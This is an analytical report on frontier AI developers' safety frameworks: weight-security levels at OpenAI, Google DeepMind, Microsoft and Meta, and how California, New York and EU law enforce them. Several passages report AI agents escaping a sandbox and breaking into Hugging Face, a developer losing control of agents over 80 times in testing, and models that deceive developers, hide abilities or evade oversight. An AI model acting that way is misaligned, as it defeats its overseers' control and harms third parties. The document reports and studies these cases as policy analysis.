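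This defence is reasonable, but some work on Astra continued while OpenAI was still defining the requirements. The company could reply that the halt applied only to a model it had formally found to be Critical, and that it did not make this finding until 1 September. On that reading, though, a developer can avoid the halt altogether by writing the standard before it announces the finding. OpenAI restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced the finding.

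OpenAI judged Astra under its existing framework, from April 2025, and did not rewrite the rule in August so that the model could pass. It announced that it would revise the framework, but its September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. That version was 16 months old in August, too old for OpenAI to have written it with Astra in mind. The 2025 revision loosened one part of the framework and tightened another. It replaced a duty to have mitigations ready in advance with a halt that OpenAI could end by specifying controls, but it also lowered the threshold for calling a model Critical. Under the 2023 wording, which required attacks across all software, Astra might have counted only as High.

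The more plausible version of this suspicion is that OpenAI had not defined Critical security in advance, and that the people who would decide on the release defined it when they already knew what defences they had and how much a delay would cost. That doesn't show that they set the standard too low. But doing so would have been much harder if the standard had been written in advance, and others could have checked it if it had been public.

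The case that OpenAI broke its word rests mainly on its 2025 statement that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, which it did not do. OpenAI can fairly say that an expectation is not a promise, but that statement had made the missing standard acceptable. A critic complained in 2025 that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical, and this was still true when Astra's results came in.

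OpenAI also did not use the framework's clause on marginal risk, which allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI said so publicly. It made no such announcement for Astra.

OpenAI probably kept to the letter of the halt clause if it had a real Critical standard in writing by 1 September, but it did not do what readers of the 2025 text had reason to expect. The framework gives no way to judge whether OpenAI protected Astra's weights well enough against a state, because OpenAI never promised to stop any particular attacker. It could partly answer this question by publishing the class of attacker that its Critical controls should defeat and having an outside auditor confirm that they do, neither of which would tell a thief much about how to get in.

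## Top security levels at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and others

OpenAI declared Astra Critical without having said which attackers its security had to stop. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is more specific and recommends a level on RAND's scale for each dangerous ability a model might gain. The highest is SL4, which RAND designed to stop most ordinary operations by leading states, and Google DeepMind recommends it only for a model that can replace Google's own AI researchers. However, it addresses this recommendation to all leading developers and leaves itself room to adopt weaker security.

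### The levels of 2024

In May 2024, the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described five levels of protection for model weights. They differed mainly in who could reach the weights:

- Level 0 was ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor login.
- Level 1, approximately RAND's third level, limited access to the raw files of the most valuable models and kept models in development apart from those in service.
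- At level 2, between RAND's third and fourth levels, nobody outside the core research team could reach the weights alone, unless the business needed it.
- At level 3, approximately RAND's fourth, people who still had such access had to use hardened, tamper-resistant workstations that logged what they did.
- At level 4, approximately RAND's fifth, people would generally have no access to the weights, even with a colleague's approval. Models would train and run on dedicated hardware, with confidential computing built into TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

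Level 4 was an ambitious goal, but Google designs its own TPUs, so it would not have to wait for an outside chipmaker to add the security features.

Google DeepMind did not say which models would need level 4. It listed seven "critical capability levels", abilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk without safeguards, but left matching them to security levels for later. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had thresholds for ASL-4 but no measures.

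The 2024 text also said that if a model reached the warning threshold in tests before its security was ready, Google DeepMind would put further development or deployment on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. A more precise test is sensible if the first one was crude and gave a false alarm, but it also meant that the company could respond to a worrying result by testing again. The stated aim was that no model should reach a critical level without appropriate security.

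Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). It planned to design the tests to give warning while a model was still at least one such interval away from a critical level. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the same sixfold margin.

### A level for each capability

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which added the missing recommendations. The current version, 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), was published on 17 April 2026 and has five critical capability levels.

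| What the model can do | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with severe additional harm expected | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks, with severe additional harm expected | SL2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation can limit the damage from a theft |
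| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale (exploratory) | SL2+ | The harm develops slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Accelerate AI research: its use has already sped up AI progress substantially compared with the past | SL3 | The acceleration comes from models combined with workflows, so the weights alone are worth less |
| Automate AI research: it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon build far more powerful systems |

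Google created SL2+ by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. These include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and a response team on duty around the clock. Earlier versions of Google's framework recommended plain SL2 for these abilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the higher standard, especially for insiders. Google's examples also include a test attack that simulates an advanced persistent threat, such as a state program, but Google does not claim that SL2+ would stop such attackers.

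Google has lowered the top of its security scale since 2024. The strongest of its original levels, level 4, corresponded roughly to RAND's SL5, and the obvious candidate for it was a model that could fully automate AI research. Google now recommends SL4 for such a model, so the security would not have to stop a state that made the theft a top priority. This broke no promise, because Google had never assigned level 4 to any capability. But Google's description of the danger fits SL5 better, as with Anthropic's recommendation for automated research. Google writes that unrestricted access to such a model "could be catastrophic" if nobody has an effective defence against rapidly improving AI.

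The measures have also become vaguer. Google says it adopts RAND's goals and principles for each level, but not RAND's lists of concrete measures. It says SL4 "may include" isolating the weights, better data-centre security, further hardening and a smaller attack surface. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that the framework did not specify the measures behind its references to RAND's levels.

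Google could fairly reply that RAND defined its levels by their results, and that a goal goes out of date more slowly than a list of measures. But the 2024 text let readers ask whether Google's chips had confidential computing yet or whether its researchers had moved to hardened workstations, and with the 2026 text they can only ask whether Google thinks it has reached SL4.

### Hacking models and the defenders' head start

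Google concedes that a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but still recommends SL2+ for it. It reasons that defenders can use AI too, so the harm from a theft would not justify hindering innovation with stronger security.

On 30 September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but released it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google's main finding, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, was that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological weapons. Google also could not rule out that Argon was approaching a lower "tracked" level for stealth, at which a model might evade human oversight.

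Under the framework, a definite finding that Argon had reached either critical level would have called for SL2+. Google could have met that recommendation with defences able to stop a criminal gang but not an intelligence service. The two levels that call for stronger security both concern AI research, where Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Parts of the research were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

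Google responded to the finding with new safeguards, but none of those thezvi describes would restrain someone who had stolen the weights. They include classifiers that check requests, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and action against the accounts of people who misuse the model. He would have liked more detail, which he assumes Google withheld to protect trade secrets.

Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was better still at this kind of work. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that it scored 88.2% on a test of finding flaws in real software and 54.8% on a test of judging whether attackers could exploit them. Google ran these tests without guardrails, so the scores are a reasonable guide to what the model could do for someone who stole its weights. Google again gave first access to a subset of cyber defenders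 and planned to extend it gradually.

Releasing a model to defenders first is a good idea because they can repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool for finding them. But this head start lasts only until attackers get the model. A state that steals Carbon in its first week can search for the same flaws at the same time, without the limits Google places on its customers. The policy therefore depends on strong weight security for as long as the head start is meant to last. Google's argument for accepting weaker security works better later, when the most important flaws have been repaired and similar models are widely available.

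A developer could account for this by protecting such a model at SL4 for its first months and then relaxing the restrictions. That would be awkward, since it isn't practical to construct a secure building for only six months of use. But a company that had already built secure facilities for its research models could use them for this too.

### Who benefits and who steals

For weapons, Google compares the people a model would help with the people who could steal it. Someone who needs an AI model's help to make a known pathogen probably cannot break into Google. But the comparison seems to assume that whoever steals the weights will keep them, when a more capable thief could sell or publish them. Google does recognise that a leak could be "highly damaging".

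A government with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps amateurs, and has reasons not to give such a model to terrorists. SL2+ is therefore easier to justify for this threshold than for hacking, where the government would be eager to use the model itself.

For accelerated research, Google argues that a thief would get the model without the workflows that make it productive. A laboratory might use a model through hundreds of internal tools, which are not part of the weights. But these tools are mostly code and instructions, which take up far less space than the weights. A limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of a terabyte for years would barely delay that of a few gigabytes. A state with a serious AI program could also build its own tools. The argument justifies somewhat less protection for the weights only if Google protects the workflows well, but the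 recommended security level covers only the weights.

The threshold for accelerated research also comes late. In 2024, a model reached this level if it could significantly accelerate research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Under version 3.1, people must already have used the model to accelerate AI progress substantially. The new wording is easier to verify because Google can check what has happened instead of forecasting. But by the time the acceleration is clear, the weights that caused it will have existed for months, protected at whatever level Google had chosen before.

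Google has "alert thresholds" to give it earlier notice, but it describes them as only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. It also says it may choose specific safeguards when a model reaches a critical level. That could be soon enough to add a filter on customers' requests, but it would be years too late to start on an isolated data centre, unless Google had already begun one for other reasons.

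Testing adds a further delay. Google now requires a full assessment before a new model's first release outside the company, but it no longer has the fixed testing schedule it had in 2024. It says it also manages risk during development "as appropriate" and tests finished training runs for large jumps in ability. Still, the only firm deadline is the external release, and a spy could steal the weights before then.

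### What a recommendation commits Google to

Google calls its security levels the minimum that "the field of frontier AI" should apply, and adds that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". A reader could take this as advice to others that doesn't bind Google itself.

Google uses its recommended security levels when deciding which risks are acceptable. A model that has reached a critical capability level is acceptable for further development or deployment only if its weights have the recommended security, or if Google judges the security adequate for some other reason. Unlike the safeguards for customers, this condition applies during development too, so if Google took it seriously, a model with inadequate security could not simply continue training.

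The alternative route is wide, however. Google gives examples of what could make lower security adequate:

- It can point to safeguards already in place, if they match or exceed the security of other models with similar abilities or risks.
- It can decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Google's standard depends on its competitors because it involves a comparison with other models, much as Anthropic's duties to delay depend on competitors. If Google and Fernhill, the invented developer, had the same rule and both applied SL2 security to a model that automates research, each could call its security adequate because it matched the other's. This would be less worrying if Google had to match the best-protected similar model, but Google does not say which model it has to match.

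The exception for publication makes sense for a model whose abilities are already widely available, since guarding its weights would not keep those abilities from attackers. But Google applies the same wording to models that automate AI research. Google seems unlikely to publish such a model, but the framework would permit it.

Google qualifies this by saying that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It does not say how much innovation it would give up for security, so outsiders cannot tell in advance whether it would accept the "substantial innovation costs" it associates with SL4.

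Google has dropped its explicit 2024 promise to put development on hold. A hold is now only implied, if Google decides that security is inadequate and no exception applies. It is also unclear who would decide. GovAI's reviewer points out that Google does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, and that it promises outside involvement only "as needed". If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities, but it does not promise to tell the public that a model's security is below the recommended level.

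A recommendation of this kind therefore commits Google only to having a reason when it falls short of SL4. Google does not have to reach SL4, start building it by a set date, or publish the reason. This is a little stronger than Anthropic's position that it cannot commit to following its own recommendations unilaterally, but much weaker than a deferred pledge.

### Is one secure developer worth little?

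Google defends this approach by arguing that its recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applied them. If one company protected its model perfectly, a state could still steal an equally good one from a competitor. The careful company would then have slowed its own research while making the world hardly safer.

A simple calculation shows how much truth there is in this. Suppose five developers have equally capable models and a state tries to steal all of them. Within a year, it has a 50% chance of success against weak security and a 5% chance against strong security, and the attempts are independent of one another. (The percentages are invented.) If *k* of the five developers have strong security, then:

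Chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.95^*k* × 0.5^(5−*k*)

| Developers with strong security | Chance that the state gets at least one model | Reduction from the latest developer to improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9% | |
| 1 | 94.1% | 2.8 points |
| 2 | 88.7% | 5.3 points |
| 3 | 78.6% | 10.2 points |
| 4 | 59.3% | 19.3 points |
| 5 | 22.6% | 36.7 points |

The first developer to improve its security reduces the risk by less than 3 percentage points, while the last reduces it by almost 37. On these assumptions, Google is right. The calculation may even overstate the first developer's effect, because a state that gives up on one company can assign more people to attacking the others.

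But the result depends heavily on the models being equally capable. If only one developer has a model that can automate research, improving its security lowers the chance of theft from 50% to 5%, whatever the other four do. Leading developers are often only a few months apart, so this lead may not last, but even a few months could matter enormously if the model speeds up the development of the next one.

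The argument is therefore weakest for whichever company is ahead. Google may not have been that company in the autumn of 2026. thezvi thought Argon was a substantial advance for Google but wasn't tempted to use it instead of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, a state that wanted the strongest model would have had better targets, so the argument had some merit in Google's own case. It would stop applying as soon as Google took the lead, but Google's recommendation would stay the same.

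The calculation also counts only whether the state gets at least one model, which assumes that further thefts do no harm. That is roughly correct for a single state, since a second model of the same quality adds little to the first. It is less plausible when several governments are trying, because each one that succeeds has its own copy to use, retrain or lose to somebody else. If the total number of thefts is what matters, the first developer to improve its security lowers the expected number by 0.45, from 2.5 to 2.05, and the last lowers it by the same amount, so each developer's improvement is worth the same whether or not the others improve.

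So the case for waiting is strongest when models are interchangeable and one theft is nearly as bad as five. Even then, it is a poor argument for only recommending SL4. The table shows that each developer's security becomes more valuable as others improve theirs. A company that believed this would want to make a conditional promise: "We will protect any model that automates research at SL4 once every other developer with such a model has agreed to do the same." That promise would never require Google to make the costly and nearly useless first move alone, and it would give the other developers a reason to agree. Saying that the field as a whole must adopt SL4 has neither effect, because Google does not say what it will do if the other developers accept.

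Such a promise would have to include the preparations that take a long time, or the agreement would protect nothing for years. Much of Google's objection also doesn't apply to those preparations, since restricting daily research is what slows innovation most.

The first developer to act can also make it cheaper for the others to follow. If Google got confidential computing to work on its own chips, for example, it could offer the result to developers that rent its machines. The calculation leaves this out because it treats each company's security as a separate decision. The omission seems particularly relevant for Google, which sells computing power and whose 2024 framework put such chips at the top of its scale.

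Google's weights may still be well protected. Google says its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, and it has commercial reasons to prevent theft. But it would have those reasons without a safety framework. The framework would add something if it showed how much protection Google will provide beyond what its own interests require.

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) focuses on abilities that could emerge in the short to medium term and leaves more speculative ones to research. This is reasonable for testing, since nobody can test for an ability that no model is close to having. It is less suitable for security planning, because some defences against states may take longer to build than the abilities take to emerge.

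Microsoft tracks three abilities in AI models: significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and expert-level work without human supervision, including AI research. It summarises these in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme in which developers describe their safety practices. Microsoft may deploy a low- or medium-risk model under appropriate safeguards. A high- or critical-risk model must go through further review and receive safety and security mitigations before deployment.

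That deadline is early enough to prevent misuse by customers, who don't have access to the model until its release, but it is late for preventing theft, because a thief can take the weights before then.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* mentions states as actors who might use a model to do harm, rather than as attackers who might steal its weights. Its threat scenarios, which describe how someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe, include state and non-state actors with high and low levels of skill. A developer can worry about a state using its model and still protect the weights only against criminals. Stealing weights also takes different skills from misusing a model, and a government with excellent hackers may have only mediocre biologists.

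Meta sets its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to one of these scenarios. If a model reaches the critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated", Meta will apply the measures listed in a table. The second condition creates a problem for weight security. Suppose Meta trains a model to refuse questions about weapons and adds a filter to block any remaining dangerous answers. The risk from customers might fall enough for Meta to call the model mitigated, but these safeguards would do little to reduce the risk from theft.

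OpenAI avoided this mistake in 2023 by basing its security requirements on how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Meta could do the same by counting only mitigations that would still work after a theft, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. The problem wouldn't arise for models whose weights Meta publishes, as it has done in the past. But a company that considers a model too dangerous to publish has in effect judged that its theft would be dangerous too.

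### How much the other policies add

Many other developers have published such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve, including those of Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. METR examines security for model weights as one of the elements.

A shared concern with weight security is encouraging, but it doesn't amount to a pledge to stop state attackers, since even SL1 is a form of weight security. In Google's recommendations, for example, only one of the five critical levels calls for security designed against a state's targeted operations.

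The table lists Google's recommendations alongside Microsoft's and Meta's triggers. The actors in Google's entries are those the security should stop from stealing the model weights, while the actors in Microsoft's and Meta's entries are people who might misuse the model.

| Developer | Trigger | Actors | Measures | If safeguards fall short | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, SL4 | Model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Leading states in their ordinary operations | RAND's goals; may include isolating the weights | Google may judge lower security adequate; otherwise the model is not acceptable for further development or deployment | 3.1, April 2026 |
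| Google DeepMind, SL3 | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Criminal syndicates and insiders | RAND's goals; may include limits on access by one person alone and on data leaving the network | Same as for SL4 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, SL2+ | Severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders | RAND's SL2, with examples of additions | Same as for SL4 | 3.1, April 2026 |
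| Microsoft | High or critical risk from weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy | People seeking weapons of mass destruction or highly disruptive cyberattacks | Further review; safety and security mitigations | Deployment has to wait for the mitigations | February 2026 |
| Meta | Critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate | State and non-state actors of high and low skill | A table of measures for critical models | The measures are themselves the response to a failure to mitigate | Version 2 |

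## Whether the law holds developers to their own pledges

For years, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. California now requires developers to follow the safety policies they publish, which makes their voluntary pledges enforceable, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Under older consumer law, a company that misleads the public about its safeguards may be liable even if no law required it to have them. The European Union imposes security duties directly, and developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice.

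### California's duty to comply

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) defines as companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires them to write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

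The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or copying by insiders or outsiders, and the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) summarises catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute allows several tiers of threshold, so a developer may reserve its strongest security for the top one.

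The statute sets no minimum level of security and does not specify which attackers a developer must guard against. A developer that promised to stop only amateurs would seem to have met the duty to describe its practices. The meaning of "unreleased" is also slightly unclear. If it refers to the weights, the duty covers every model whose weights the developer keeps to itself, including models it sells access to. If it refers to the model, the duty ends when customers get access, although the weights are then at least as attractive to a thief. The first reading fits the wording better.

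A developer can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve either. It may also redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity or national security, as long as it describes the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

Each violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue, so someone harmed by a stolen model could not use the law to claim damages. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a tenth of what RAND thought a state might spend on a single ordinary operation. A thief could therefore easily spend more on stealing the weights than the developer would pay for leaving them exposed. Penalties can add up, but it is unclear whether a court would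 count a missing data centre as one violation or as one for each day or model.

California might not hear of a theft. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, which includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI did not have to report even the Hugging Face break-in. According to the National Law Review summary, unauthorised access to weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. A developer would probably not have to report an intelligence service that quietly copied a model and used it for research.

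### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It has the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final version cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

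Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so the rules on weights and on changing a framework are probably similar. They also dropped the original act's requirement that developers adopt their safety protocols and give them to the authorities before releasing a model, a change that matters for deferred pledges. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that developers still have to publish their plans, but no longer before a release.

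New York could still end up stricter than California, because a new state office can make rules under the RAISE Act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Lawyers would have to determine whether the office could use that power to set a minimum level of weight security.

### The European security goal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, regardless of what a company has pledged. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how signatories can comply.

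A signatory must set a "security goal" specifying which attackers its defences should stop. At a minimum, the goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given its models' current and likely future capabilities. This minimum does not name state attackers, but a company whose model can automate AI research would struggle to argue that it does not expect them.

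The Code also lets a signatory stage its defences as its models become more capable, so it permits deferred pledges. It does not specify how early a developer must start on defences that take a long time to build. A developer could cite the staging rule to explain why it has no isolated network yet, and a regulator could reply that the goal has to reflect expected capabilities as well as current ones. The regulator would have the better argument if the developer's own forecasts showed its models reaching the threshold before the network could be ready.

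### Amending the framework a week before release

Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer, is subject to all three regimes and has signed the Code. It has promised to hold its top models on an isolated network and to pause training if a model passes the test before the network is ready. On 1 March a model passes while the network is still unfinished, but Fernhill continues training. On 24 May it replaces the whole promise with "security appropriate to the risk", and on 31 May it releases the model.

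| What Fernhill does | California | New York, from 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains from March to May without the network | Breaches the duty to comply with its framework | Probably the same | Breach if its defences fall short of its security goal |
| Weakens the framework on 24 May | Allowed, if it publishes the text and a justification by 23 June | Probably similar | Allowed, but the goal must still cover the attackers it should expect |
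| Releases the model on 31 May | No breach of the new framework | Probably the same | Breach if the security is inadequate for those attackers |

In California, the amendment probably does not excuse Fernhill for the twelve weeks before it, because the company had a duty to comply with the text then in force. Fernhill risks a fine for that period. But the amendment makes the release it wanted lawful, and the company has no duty to finish the network.

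The 30 days also run past the release, so Fernhill could put the model on sale on 31 May and explain itself more than three weeks later. By the release date, it would have to publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took to fulfil its framework. Stating there that it had kept to its framework throughout would be a separate breach, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Leaving the old promise on its website until late June might also be misleading.

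Fernhill could have avoided this by amending the framework on 28 February, a day before the test. SB 53 does not stop a developer from withdrawing a pledge just before it applies, and Anthropic did roughly that in 2026. A trigger that depended on Fernhill's own judgement would also have helped the company, which could have spent the spring deciding whether the trigger had been met.

Fernhill would find it harder to escape the European rules by rewriting its framework, because the duty to provide adequate security does not come from that framework. What counts as adequate is open to argument, but Fernhill's old promise would be fairly good evidence against the company.

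### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* called it the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, those safeguards included protections against a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI appeared not to have put these protections in place.

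OpenAI replied that it needed these protections only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had written this in the model's system card. It conceded to Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Its tests and experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model, although it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxies.

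Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

The safeguards did not concern theft, but the defence would work equally well for weight security. If a developer can settle the meaning of its framework in a document it publishes with the model, it can narrow a promise on release day without calling the change an amendment, and so without publishing a justification. OpenAI may have described its original intention honestly, but outsiders would have found that easier to believe if it had published the clarification earlier.

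A similar argument followed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several critics who thought the models involved had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but pointed out that the definition requires unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer the question.

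### California sues OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging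 Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition includes unlawful business practices, so the state might still rely on SB 53 for that claim. But the state's main accusation is of an older kind, that a company's public assurances did not match its conduct.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. One maximum fine under SB 53 equals 400 such penalties. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, which could be a much larger sum.

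If the state wins, developers will have more reason to be careful about what they say, which could help or harm weight security. A company would need evidence to claim that its weights are safe from intelligence services, but if it never says which attackers it can stop, a court has no claim to find misleading. OpenAI did not say which attackers it could stop for Astra.

### Firmer or vaguer?

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking a clear promise but not for making a vague one. Fernhill's lawyers would probably keep a sentence about "strong protection against advanced attackers" but want to delete the thirty-person limit and the pause, because a prosecutor could prove that Fernhill had broken those. Johnston described the law's demands as little more than choosing a voluntary plan and being honest about it. The legislature gave its aim as transparency in the findings reproduced in AGORA's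 *California SB 53* (2025).

A developer can also keep two documents, a cautious one to comply with the law and a more ambitious one that it calls voluntary. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Separating the documents makes it harder to argue that every promise in the voluntary one is binding. The law can still apply to the voluntary document, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

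The law does discourage quiet changes. In 2024, Anthropic dropped its promise to plan its finances for a pause and left the change out of its changelog. If a developer now removes something material from a framework covered by SB 53, it has to publish a reason.

Since California passed the law in September 2025, developers have strengthened some of their policies and weakened others. Google raised its recommended security for several dangerous abilities from SL2 to SL2+ in April 2026. Anthropic moved protection against states into recommendations that it does not commit to following unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's latest index, which KQED cites, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

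Liability doesn't explain the weaker promises very well, because developers were loosening their pledges before they could be fined for breaking them. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to define ASL-4 in March 2025, and in April OpenAI replaced its duty to have mitigations ready, both before SB 53 passed. Anthropic's stated reasons for its 2026 rewrite were competition, ambiguous tests and the cost of safeguards. It didn't list liability, but that proves little, since companies rarely disclose that their lawyers asked for vaguer wording. Given the timing, the law has at most added to an existing incentive to weaken pledges.

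OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants better cybersecurity throughout a model's development, specifically to stop models from getting around internal controls. That would help contain a developer's own agents but would not require the developer to defend against spies.

A more useful amendment for deferred pledges would let a developer apply a weakened framework only to models it began training after publishing that framework. Fernhill could still abandon its promise for later models, but not for the model that had just passed the test.
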